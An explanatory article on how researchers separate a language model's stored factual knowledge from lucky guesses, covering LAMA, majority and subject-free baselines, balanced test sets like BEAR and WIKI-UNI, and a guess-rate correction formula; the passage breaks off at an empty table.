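# Controls that separate knowing a fact from guessing it in language models

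## What a factual probe asks, and how a right answer can be a guess

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or a missing word. Much of that text states facts, so a trained model can often correctly complete a sentence such as "The capital of France is". Researchers use incomplete sentences like this one, and ordinary questions, to find out which facts a model has learned. These sentences and questions are called factual probes.

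A model can answer a factual probe correctly for several reasons. It may name a French actor's native language because it stored that fact, because the actor's name sounds French, or because "French" is the most common answer to such questions. Since 2019, researchers have developed controls to tell these cases apart. Most are comparison scores that show how well a model would do if it knew nothing about the particular person or thing in the question.

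### Fact triples and the LAMA test set

Most of this work represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Jean Marais, native language, French). Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores its facts in this form. A tester can use a template to turn any of them into a probe, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is" followed by a gap. The object the test set lists as correct is called the gold answer.

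Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, together with a collection of facts called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly predicted the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact.

The part of LAMA that later studies use most draws on T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples matched to sentences in Wikipedia. It covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, 34,039 in all, and each relation has one hand-written template. Every gold answer is a single token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads and writes as one unit. Longer answers would have required extra text-generation settings that made the measurement less clear. The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of facts for which the model ranks the gold answer first among about 21,000 candidate tokens. The published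 figure averages this score over relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

BERT-large, a gap-filling model that Google released in 2018, scored 32.3%. It did better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on many-to-many relations such as shared borders (24.3%). BERT is tiny by current standards, but this way of testing is still used. Newer studies mostly ask a plain question and use a second language model to check whether the reply matches the gold answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 1,700 questions.

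Petroni and colleagues cautioned that although BERT-large beat the other models, "this does not mean it does so for the right reasons"; it might have learned which words tend to occur together. One of their results also suggests this. BERT's accuracy rose with the number of times the object appeared in its training text, but they saw no such link for the subject. If the model were looking up facts about individual people and places, we would expect mentions of them to matter. A model that tends to give common answers would produce the pattern they found.

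### The quiz, and the routes to a right answer

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) imagine a person who claims to know many facts. You ask for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, and they correctly answer "French". But Jean is a typical French name, so you ask about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. They answer "Italian", which is wrong. The person has scored 50%, but you now doubt that they knew Marais's native language either.

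BERT behaved like this person. For five French-speaking actors, its smaller version gave French for Marais, Italian for Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. BERT may well have stored the fact about Marais, but the name alone would have produced the same answer, so the answer is very weak evidence that it did. Poerner and colleagues concluded that LAMA could not separate skill at reading names from memory for facts, so they made a filtered version, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names").

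Anything in the question, other than the identity of the subject, that makes the gold answer easier to guess is a cue. With cues in the picture, at least six routes lead to a right answer:

- The model stored the fact, perhaps from a biography in its training text, and retrieves it.
- The subject's name hints at the answer. This is a name cue. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the sentence "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may add "Sweden" because it knows where the author was born, or because it assumes that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born there. Other names simply contain the answer, as with the maker of the Apple Watch.
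- One object is the usual answer for the relation, whoever the subject is. How often each object is the answer makes up the relation's answer prior. A model that said "French" to every native-language question in LAMA would collect a good many points.
- The wording of the prompt favours an answer. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because its training text so often has London after those words. Adam Doe plays no part in it.
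- The prompt contains exemplars, solved examples that come before the question. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied prompts that state Obama's birthplace and then ask for that of Steve Jobs. In BERT, such examples mainly helped the model to produce an answer of the right type, here a place. They did not help it to choose among places.
- The test itself learned the answer. Some testers tune the prompt, or train a small classifier on the model's internal states, using other facts about the same relation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that tuned prompts could draw some correct answers even out of a network with random parameters, which had never learned from any text at all.

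The routes overlap, and a single right answer rarely shows which one the model took. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiments. A tester can more easily estimate how many of the right answers in a whole test set a guesser would have got.

### Accuracy, knowledge and the guess rate

That calculation needs three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Let k be the share of facts it knows. Let g be the guess rate, the share of questions that it would answer correctly without knowing the fact. If the model is right whenever it knows the fact, and right at the rate g on all the others, then

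a = k + (1 − k)g

and, solving for k,

k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 native-language questions right, so a = 0.7, and that guessing from names alone would get half of such questions right, so g = 0.5. Then k = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The model knows 400 of the facts, guesses on the other 600, and gets 300 of those right by luck, for a total of 700.

The estimate is quite sensitive to g. Had the guesser's rate been 0.6, the same 700 right answers would have implied k = 0.25.

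*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) derives the same equation for multiple-choice tests, where a uniform guesser's success rate is one divided by the number of options. Gemma-3-12B, one of the models in the study, scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. With g = 0.25, the equation gives k = 0.18, so by this estimate more than half of the model's right answers were lucky guesses.

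Open questions have no such simple value for g. A guesser who picked at random from LAMA's 21,000 candidate tokens would almost never be right, so g would be close to zero. Real models instead guess from the subject's name, the most common answer, or the wording of the sentence, and each of these habits has its own success rate. Each control described below estimates g for a different kind of guesser: one that knows only which answers are common, one that sees the question without its subject, or one that sees only the name. The formula is a simplification because it treats each fact as either fully known or blindly guessed.

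### Why accuracy is not a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues instead argued that their test measured a lower bound on what a model knows. They had written one template per relation by hand, and they saw that another wording did better for some relations. A model might therefore hold a fact but fail to produce it because the prompt was poor. They compared this to an ordinary database, where a search for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the relation is stored as "works-for".

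The part of this argument about hidden facts has held up well. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models by measuring how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one, scoring the answers either by the model's output probabilities or by a classifier that read its internal states. The classifier did better, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. The classifier was trained on other questions about the same relations, so it could have learned some answers from them, which is the last route in the list above. The researchers limited this risk by choosing relations they judged hard to guess, such as spouse and record label.

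Recent results for larger models show the same pattern. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts in its test but fail to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answer directly. They fail on 11–12% when they reason first.

Accuracy isn't a reliable lower bound on the share of facts a model knows, because poor prompts lower it but lucky guesses raise it. Suppose a model knows 40% of the facts, and a prompt elicits only half of those. If the model guesses on the other 80% of questions and is right half the time (g = 0.5), it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Its accuracy is 20 points higher than the share of facts it knows, despite the poor prompt.

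If the tester puts that 0.6 through the formula with the right g, the result is 0.2, the share of facts that this prompt actually brought out. This is a lower bound on the 0.4. So the 2019 claim holds only if the tester corrects the score for guessing and does not set g too low.

The lower-bound reading encouraged a search for better prompts, but a prompt can score higher without drawing out more knowledge. For the relation between people and the cities where they worked, Cao and colleagues report that the template "x used to work in y" scored 11% with BERT-large, while "x was born in y" scored 40% on the same questions. They attribute the gain to a closer match between the answers the wording favours and the answers common in LAMA. Reading the scores as lower bounds would instead mean that a prompt about birthplaces had uncovered hidden facts about workplaces.

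More generous scoring rules run the same risk. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a fact as accessible if at least one variant of the question draws a correct answer, and tries 30 paraphrases along with several instructions and sampling settings. This is a sensible way to find facts that a single wording would miss, but it also gives the model many more chances to guess correctly. If the model guessed independently on each of 30 paraphrases, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time, 96% of the facts it did not know would pass. In practice, models repeat guesses across wordings, so the true figure must be lower, but g for "right at least once" must still be higher than g for a single question.

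### What counts as knowing

All this assumes that a lucky guess is not knowledge, and most philosophers would agree. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) take five definitions from the philosophical literature and ask what each would require of a language model. One defines knowledge as true belief, which excludes a guess because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs. Another also requires a justification, which a guess lacks. A third requires the knower to reach the truth by aiming at it, which excludes truths reached by accident. This third definition got the most support in their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it.

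The controls need only a weaker definition of knowing than any of these. From here on, a model knows a fact if it gives the gold answer because of information it stored about that particular subject. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs, and it does not require consistency. Fierro and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B said that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. The model could still count here as knowing that platypuses are mammals. A model may also know a fact that it could have guessed, in which case the probe cannot show that it knows the fact.

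A model that answers "French" for Jean Marais because of his first name is relying on a fact about people called Jean, who tend to speak French, rather than a fact about Marais. This educated guess could still be called knowledge under the nearest of the five definitions, which treats knowledge as belief that helps the believer make correct predictions, though 60% of the philosophers in the survey disagreed with that definition. The case for calling it knowledge is stronger when the name nearly determines the answer, as with the Apple Watch. But the same habit gives the wrong answer, "Italian", for Daniel Ceccaldi, and nothing in the reply marks it as a guess. The regularity therefore belongs in g, however useful it may be, and k counts only facts about particular subjects.

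## Checking how far common answers alone would score

The majority baseline is the score of a guesser who ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer. A tester can compute it from the answer key without running a model, so it is the easiest way to estimate the guess rate g.

### Computing the baseline

For one relation, the score from always giving the most common answer is the share of questions with that gold answer. French is the answer to about 60% of LAMA's 977 native-language questions, so always saying "French" scores about 60%. The overall score is the average over relations, just as it is for the model. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported an average of 22.0% for LAMA's 41 relations.

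The baseline varies a lot between relations. For the two that concern capital cities, nearly every answer occurs once and the baseline averages 1.8%. But Zhong and colleagues report that 60% of the answers for native language are French and 72% of those for continent are Antarctica. The Antarctica figure is so high because a random sample of Wikidata picks up many obscure entries, as Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR*, including small islands near Antarctica such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. So the common answers in a test set may not be the common answers in the world, or in the text a model learned from.

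The guesser that scores 22.0% also has an unfair advantage, because its answers were chosen using LAMA's own answer key. Zhong and colleagues removed this advantage by finding the most common answer for each relation in a separate collection of Wikidata facts, none of them in LAMA, and giving that answer to every LAMA question about that relation. This scored 17.3%. Nearly all of the drop came from many-to-many relations, where the score halved from 22.0% to 11.0%. On many-to-one relations, such as place of birth, it fell only from 23.9% to 23.2%.

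Hindsight raises a guesser's score more in small test sets. If ten questions share the same ten equally likely answers, one answer will usually turn up two or three times by luck. A guesser with the answer key can score 20% or 30% by always giving that answer, but without the key the expected score is 10%. For LAMA, it seems reasonable to treat 22.0% as a ceiling and 17.3% as what a guesser could get from knowing roughly how Wikidata is skewed.

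BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 31.1% with LAMA's hand-written templates. With a guessing rate of g = 0.22, the guessing formula gives k = (0.311 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.12. BERT-base would then know about 12% of the facts, and more than 60% of its right answers would be guesses. With g = 0.173, the estimate of known facts rises to 17%.

### One relation at a time

Both estimates pool very different relations. The table below applies the formula to five of them separately, using Zhong and colleagues' results for BERT-base with the hand-written templates. The baseline is the score of the guesser without the answer key.

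| Relation | Majority baseline | BERT-base accuracy | Estimated share known (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 8.9% | 85.5% | 84% |
| Member of | 2.2% | 67.1% | 66% |
| Native language | 60.1% | 72.2% | 30% |
| Religion | 53.7% | 0.6% | −115% |
| Continent | 72.3% | 25.4% | −169% |

The estimates in the last two rows are negative because BERT did worse than a guesser who always gives the same answer, so it can't have been guessing that way. BERT fell below this baseline on at least 13 of the 41 relations, and in the pooled estimate these shortfalls offset knowledge it shows on other relations. Since a share of known facts can't be negative, you could instead apply the formula to each relation, set negative results to zero, and then average. This raises the estimate from 17% to roughly 24%.

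The religion row mostly reflects the wording of the template. LAMA's template says that someone "is affiliated with the [blank] religion", and BERT almost never completed it correctly. Jiang and colleagues found that "who converted to" scored 60 points higher. Most of that gain need not reflect recovered knowledge, because always naming the most common religion would have scored 53.7%. The new template beats that by only six or seven points, which puts k at roughly 14%.

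The manufacturer row errs in the other direction. Its 8.9% baseline accounts for a guesser who names the same company every time, but not for one who sees "BMW" in "BMW E9", so 84% is surely too high. Removing names that reveal the answer still leaves the problem of common answers. On LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA without such names, BERT-base scored 21.8%, while the majority baseline scored 23.8%, slightly more than it did on the full set.

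### What a guesser could score and what the model did

A majority baseline is the best score available to someone who ignores the subject. To see why, let p(o) be the share of questions whose gold answer is o, and q(o) the share of the time that the guesser says o. If the guesser ignores the subject, its expected score is

g = Σ p(o) q(o), summed over all answers o.

This sum is largest when the guesser always gives the commonest answer. Any other habit scores less, or at best the same.

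Suppose 60% of the answers are French and ten other languages share the rest equally, at 4% each. Always saying "French" would score 0.6. A guesser who says "French" 60% of the time and each of the other languages 4% of the time would score 0.6² + 10 × 0.04² = 0.376. On the native-language relation, where BERT-base scored 72.2%, using 0.376 instead of 0.6 for g would raise k, the estimate of knowledge, from 30% to 55%. The majority baseline therefore gives the lowest estimate for this kind of guessing, and the true figure depends on how the model answers when it doesn't know.

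Testers can get some idea of how much a model relies on common answers by counting how often it gives them. For the relation "position held", the gold answer is "bishop" in 27.3% of LAMA's questions. Zhong and colleagues report that BERT-base said "bishop" only 9.5% of the time with the hand-written template, so it wasn't relying on the majority answer there. But prompts tuned on other facts often make a model give the most common answer far too frequently.

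The continent relation is harder to interpret. BERT-base got about 248 of 975 questions right. Zhong and colleagues' breakdown implies that about 240 of these were places in Antarctica, and that BERT got only eight of the 270 other places right. It clearly didn't answer "Antarctica" every time, or it would have got 705 right. But a model that answered "Antarctica" a third of the time, more or less at random, would get as many Antarctic places right as a model that had learned the location of a third of them. To distinguish the two, you need to know how often the model answers "Antarctica" for places elsewhere.

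The low score on those 270 places is also partly due to the template rather than a lack of knowledge. The template says only that a place "is located in" a blank, without specifying a continent. For Snowdon, BERT answered "Wales", which is true, but LAMA counts it as wrong because the gold answer is "Europe".

### Knowing only the type of answer

"Wales" was the wrong type of answer. A guesser who knows that the answer must be a continent has far fewer options than one who chooses from LAMA's 21,000 candidate tokens. How much this helps depends on how many answers the relation has. A random pick from seven continents is right one time in seven, but a random pick from several hundred cities is almost never right. LAMA's relations have about 151 different answers each on average, and picking at random from the right list would score about 2% overall.

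A list of possible answers isn't much help by itself, but the right list makes other clues far more useful. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, measured how well a very simple method could do with such a list. For each relation, they listed every object that occurs as an answer and let the systems choose only from that list. One system was BERT-base, which received the usual sentence with a gap.

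The other was fastText, an older method that gives each word a static vector, here a list of 300 numbers that stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. It learns the vectors from Wikipedia, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. To answer a question, the researchers took the vector for the subject's name (averaging if the name had several pieces), compared it with the vector of every answer on the list, and chose the closest by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The method receives only the subject and the list of possible answers, not the relation.

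FastText scored 41.2% and BERT-base 39.6%, against a majority baseline of 22.0%. BERT's score was about eight points higher than when it chose from the whole vocabulary, which suggests that it had lost points by giving answers of the wrong type.

Dufter and colleagues tested whether BERT and fastText were simply giving the most common answer by removing every question whose gold answer was the most common one for its relation. BERT's score fell from 39.6% to 35.7%, while fastText's rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. Common answers had therefore helped BERT somewhat, but neither system was relying on them alone. BERT also used a narrower range of answers, averaging 85 per relation against fastText's 119, and mostly answered "jazz" for musical genre.

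FastText's vector for a subject reflects the text around that subject's name in Wikipedia, so its answers aren't blind guesses. Using 41.2% as g in the formula to conclude that BERT knew nothing would therefore be a mistake. FastText correctly matched Kenny G with the saxophone, while BERT answered "guitar". But fastText doesn't take the meaning of the question into account. For the language of *The Vampyre*, an English story, its answer was Gothic, and for Nat King Cole's instrument it was the saxophone, when the gold answer was the piano. BERT answered both of these correctly.

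The comparison is better evidence of how much of a LAMA score requires knowledge of the relation. Information about which things go together, plus the right type of answer, was enough to score about 40%. Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may work similarly, by finding the closest match of the right type. Similar totals can't establish that, since the two systems got different questions right. The result also depended on fastText's vocabulary of a million entries, which gave far more names their own vector. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, fastText scored only 26.9%.

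The researchers repeated the test in nine other languages with a multilingual version of BERT. Here the plain majority baseline was the more damaging comparison, as the model scored below it in six of the nine languages. In Thai, for example, the model scored 13.5%, while the most common answers would have scored 23.7%.

### Giving every answer the same weight

Testers can also change the scoring so that guessing common answers gives no advantage. Jiang and colleagues averaged over answers instead of questions. For questions about people's native language, they computed BERT's accuracy separately for French speakers, Italian speakers, and so on, then averaged the results. Always answering "French" would score 100% for French speakers and zero for every other group.

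A guesser that ignores the subject and answers o a share q(o) of the time will be right on that share of the questions whose answer is o. Averaging these accuracies over n possible answers, with each answer weighted equally, gives Σ q(o) / n. This can't exceed 1/n, because the shares add up to at most one. On LAMA, averaging this way lowers the majority baseline from 22.0% to 2.2%.

BERT-base drops only from 31.1% to 22.8%. The formula then gives k = (0.228 − 0.022) / (1 − 0.022) = 0.21, well above the 12% from the ordinary average. The two estimates are compatible because they weight the facts differently. The 0.21 estimate gives a language with a single speaker in the test set as much weight as French, which has nearly 600, so one lucky answer can move the score a good deal.

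If you are building a new test set, a better remedy is to balance the answers from the start. Cao and colleagues made a balanced version of LAMA, but seven relations supplied more than half of its questions. Wiland and colleagues later balanced both the answers and the relations in BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts from 60 relations. In 46 of these relations, there are at most 25 possible answers, and each occurs equally often. The other 14 are one-to-one relations, in which each answer occurs once.

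BEAR also ranks complete sentences instead of having the model fill a gap. For each fact, the tester writes one sentence per possible answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu") and checks which one the model gives the highest probability. This works for answers of any length, and for models that predict the next word as well as those that fill gaps. Every option is also the right type of answer. Each relation has three templates, and the published score is the average across them.

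Random choice scores 4.7% on BEAR. BERT-base scored 18.4%, the smallest GPT-2 13.5%, and Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, 66.9%. Correcting for random choice lowers BERT-base to 14%, a loss of about a quarter of its score, but lowers Llama-2-13B only to 65%, because a small guess rate matters much less for a model that is right most of the time.

Models generally did worse on BEAR than on LAMA for the relations the two share. Wiland and colleagues attribute this to BEAR's balanced answers and its removal of names that reveal the answer. Their filter compares spellings, so it catches "Apple Watch" but would miss a French-sounding surname. The 4.7% figure therefore still underestimates how well a model could score by guessing from names.

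The set also favours well-known subjects. For most relations, it includes only people, places and things whose Wikipedia pages had at least 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. BERT's 14% here and its 12% on LAMA are estimates for quite different populations of facts, and are probably close only by coincidence.

### Multiple-choice questions

On a multiple-choice test with n options, the guessing rate g is 1/n for someone who learns nothing from the options. But the options often contain clues. The correct one may be longer, more carefully worded, or the odd one out.

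Showing a model the answer options without the question measures how well it can score from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models, including Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, on three tests of science, general knowledge and common sense. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct. Llama-2-70B did best, scoring 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline, on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

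For a model that scores 80% on a test with four options, raising g from 0.25 to 0.585 lowers k from 0.73 to 0.52.

The models might have seen the tests during training and remembered the correct letters. The researchers checked this by showing the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer repeated four times, so that only memory of the letter could help. The models rarely beat the baseline, and then only slightly. A more likely explanation for HellaSwag is that style alone may give the answer away, because people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

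But a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to infer the question and then answer it. They examined 43 science questions for which Llama-2-70B invented a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct option. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. If a model reconstructs the question and then answers it from stored facts, it knows the fact, and counting that success as guessing makes k too low. The options-only score is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of g, with 1/n as the usual lower estimate.

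Some newer tests add options to lower the guess rate, but models can still score well above chance from the options alone. *MMLU-Pro* went from four options to ten by having GPT-4-Turbo write more wrong ones, which lowered chance to 10%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 23% on it from the options alone, and more after training on the task. On SuperGPQA, a set of hard questions that its makers wrote with help from language models, the options-only score was 34% against a chance level of 10%. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and also has ten options, it was 51% with neither the image nor the question. Using g = 0.1 in the formula for any of these tests would credit a model with a good deal of knowledge it may not have.

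*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, checks each question for shortcuts. Three strong models try to answer from the options alone, and a majority vote decides whether the question contains a shortcut. The results support the caution about reconstructed questions. Models did much better on questions that they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on those flagged for shortcuts. Deleting every question that a model can answer from the options alone would therefore remove many that it can answer without a shortcut, possibly because it knows the answer.

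## Asking the question without its subject

The majority baseline is the best score possible without using the subject, but a model that guesses may score much lower. A tester can see how the model guesses by removing the subject from the question. For example, the tester can change "Steve Jobs was born in" to "He was born in" and record the probability the model gives each possible answer under both prompts. Comparing the two sets of probabilities shows how much the name affects them.

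With a gap-filling model such as BERT, the tester can replace the subject with a second gap, as in "[blank] was born in [blank]", and read the answer from the last gap. Models that predict the next word usually have no symbol for a gap, so the tester replaces the subject with a generic word or, as in a method described below, with the names of other people. The model's answers to these prompts form the subject-free baseline.

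Subject-free templates also give a value for the guess rate g, for a guesser who sees only the wording. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) took BERT-base's top answer to each subject-free template and used it for every LAMA question about that relation. With the hand-written templates, this scored 5.2%, against 22.0% for the majority baseline. So the answers BERT favours from the wording alone are mostly not the most common answers in LAMA.

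BERT-base scored 37.1% in this study, where it could choose only among answers of the right type. Under the guessing formula, the share of known facts is 34% with g = 0.052, or 19% with the majority baseline as g. The 34% is probably too high, because a model that knows nothing about a person can still guess from the person's name.

### BERT's favourite answers on two test sets

Cao and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, using BERT-large, to find out whether the model's answers followed the facts in a test set or the wording of the questions. They needed a second test set with the same wording and different answers, so they built WIKI-UNI, a balanced version of LAMA. They drew up to 50,000 Wikidata facts for each of LAMA's 41 relations, counted how often each answer occurred, dropped the answers that were rarer than the median, and cut the others down to the median. That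 left about 70,000 facts, with every answer equally common within its relation.

BERT's answers were almost as concentrated on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA. If they had followed the facts, they would have been far more evenly spread on WIKI-UNI.

| Average over 41 relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five commonest gold answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Questions covered by BERT-large's five commonest predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
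| Accuracy of BERT-large | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The middle row implies that BERT got at least 44% of the WIKI-UNI questions wrong by giving one of its five most frequent answers. It gave those answers to 52.2% of the questions, but no five answers are correct for more than 7.8% of them.

Cao and colleagues also compared how often BERT gave each answer on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation was above 0.8 in more than half of the relations. They then masked the subjects and compared the resulting probabilities with BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI, and this correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. Both results held for templates written by hand, mined from text, or tuned by a search algorithm. RoBERTa-large, a similar gap-filling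 model from 2019, behaved in much the same way, and its accuracy fell from 23.65% on LAMA to 13.59% on WIKI-UNI.

They concluded that BERT was mostly doing "guided guessing". It chose from the answers that the question's wording favoured, and the subject influenced its choice only moderately. They took this to mean that such models could not serve as reliable stores of facts.

### What a high correlation leaves open

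The table is good evidence that BERT overused its favourites. The correlations are much weaker evidence about how much it knew. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, the same share for every answer, and guesses the rest with its subject-free probabilities, m(o) for answer o. On a balanced test set with n possible answers, we would expect it to give answer o on a share

k/n + (1 − k) m(o)

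of the questions. This is a straight-line function of m(o), so the expected shares correlate perfectly with the subject-free probabilities whatever k is, as long as it is below 1.

If three languages have subject-free probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that knows 90% of the facts will give them as answers on 36%, 33% and 31% of the questions. The correlation between these shares and the subject-free probabilities is 1, although the model guesses on only 10% of the questions. With real data, chance would make the correlation less exact, but you still couldn't tell from a high correlation whether the model knows most of the facts or very few.

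Accuracy on WIKI-UNI is more informative. The most common answer covers only 1.68% of its questions on average, so a model that ignores the subject has an expected score no higher than that. BERT-large scored nearly ten times as much, so it must have used the subject to answer many of the questions. The guessing formula gives k = 0.15 on WIKI-UNI, with g = 0.0168, and k = 0.11 on LAMA, with the majority baseline as g. The two sets contain different facts, so the gap between these estimates means little. But the fall in accuracy from 30% on LAMA to 16% on WIKI-UNI doesn't show that BERT knew less on WIKI-UNI, because fewer lucky guesses would be enough to explain it.

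Masking the subject also hides what kind of thing the sentence is about. "[Blank] was born in [blank]" could be about a person, a band or a style of music. Cao and colleagues found that some relations had low correlations mainly because the subject had pointed BERT to a different type of answer. So if the answers change when the name is put back, the model may have learned only that the question is about a footballer, say, without recalling anything about that particular footballer.

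"He was born in" is a more natural sentence, but it brings in whatever the model associates with men. A chat model is also likely to ask who "he" is. Xu and colleagues, who also used masks, acknowledge that masking may not be the best way to estimate the influence of the wording.

### Prompts that fit the test set

The subject-free distribution can also help to explain why some prompts score higher than others. Cao and colleagues measured how far it was from the distribution of gold answers in LAMA, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p(o) for the share of gold answers that are o, one way to write this is

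KL = Σ p(o) log [p(o) / m(o)], summed over all answers o.

It is zero when the distributions match, and large when the model gives very little probability to answers that are common in the test set.

Prompts with a smaller divergence scored higher. The hand-written templates scored 30.36% with an average divergence of 12.27, the mined ones 39.49% with 10.40, and the tuned ones 40.36% with 10.27. For citizenship, the template "x is y citizen" scored 0% with a divergence of 24.67, while "x returned to y" scored 43.58% with a divergence of 6.32, even though returning to a country doesn't imply citizenship. Cao and colleagues concluded that "better" prompts simply fit LAMA's answers better.

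But the divergence also falls when a prompt starts to elicit the right type of answer. LAMA's gold answers for citizenship are names of countries, and "is France citizen" is ungrammatical, so that template gave BERT little basis for predicting a country. "Returned to" can at least be followed by one. Some of the 44-point gain could therefore come from facts that BERT had stored but the clumsy template had failed to elicit.

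Xu and colleagues' results help separate these explanations, because BERT could choose only answers of the right type. OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues' method of tuning prompts, beat the hand-written templates by 12.6 points on LAMA but by only 3.1 points on WIKI-UNI, where common answers give no advantage. When Xu and colleagues always gave the answer that the prompt's wording favoured, they scored 16.5% on LAMA with OptiPrompt, three times their score with the hand-written templates. Cao and colleagues therefore seem largely right about tuned prompts.

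### Parts of the network that respond to the relation

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) investigated why a model would favour some answers before it has been given the subject of the question. They studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, using 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each logit is very nearly a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, so the researchers could calculate how much each part added to the score for any word, such as "France".

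They looked mainly at attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads drew almost entirely on the subject and promoted words connected with it, even words that didn't fit the question, such as "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads drew almost entirely on the words for the relation. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the most important of these promoted England, the Netherlands, France, Germany and many other places. These heads promoted some answers more than others, but how strongly they promoted each one barely changed with the subject. The network's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, also promoted many answers of the right type at the last word of the prompt.

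The right answer scores highest because both the subject and the relation add to its score. For the Eiffel Tower, "France" scored highest, followed by "Belgium" and then "Paris". Across all the prompts, 18% of the right answer's score came from the subject heads, 24% from the relation heads, 27% from heads that drew on both, and 30% from the MLP layers.

This would explain the pattern Cao and colleagues saw in BERT, if BERT works in a similar way. When the model has little information about the subject, its answer depends mostly on the general push from the relation. But the same push contributes to answers the model does know, so its presence doesn't show that an answer is a guess.

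Chughtai and colleagues studied only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words, so they didn't observe guessing directly. Saynova and colleagues separated guesses from recalled facts in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Late MLP layers at the last word of the prompt mattered most for guesses and answers based on surface cues, while layers in the middle of the network mattered for recalled facts. This fits the idea that the MLP layers promote answers that are likely given the relation.

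The division of labour may be less clear in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, a head that attended only to the relation still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Information about the subject had evidently reached the relation's words before the head attended to them, because the head promoted the same sports for everyone when the researchers stopped those words from drawing on the subject's name.

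### Dividing or subtracting the subject-free probability

If a model adds a push from the wording to the evidence from the subject, a tester can try to take the push out again. Write P(o | s, r) for the probability of answer o when the question names subject s and relation r, and P(o | r) for its probability without the subject. The tester can divide the first by the second, or subtract the second from the first, and then pick the answer with the highest result. Here is an invented example with three possible native languages:

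| Answer | Without subject | With subject | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.20 |
| Italian | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.60 | +0.12 |
| Danish | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.80 | +0.08 |

Without a correction, the answer is French, even though naming the person made French less likely. Subtracting each answer's probability when the person isn't named gives Italian. Dividing by that probability instead gives Danish, because division gives more weight to a small rise when the starting probability is low.

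Division has the clearer justification. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to P(s | o, r), the probability of this subject among all those with that answer. Dividing therefore removes the model's prior over answers and keeps the information that comes from the subject. This is ideal when all answers are equally common, but otherwise it discards useful information.

Xu and colleagues subtract at an earlier stage, from the vector BERT uses to compute its scores for the gap. They subtract the vector BERT produces when the subject is missing. The scores depend linearly on this vector, and subtracting scores corresponds to dividing probabilities, so the two corrections are equivalent apart from a fixed offset for each word. The table shows accuracy with BERT-base before and after the correction.

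| Prompts | LAMA before | LAMA after | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
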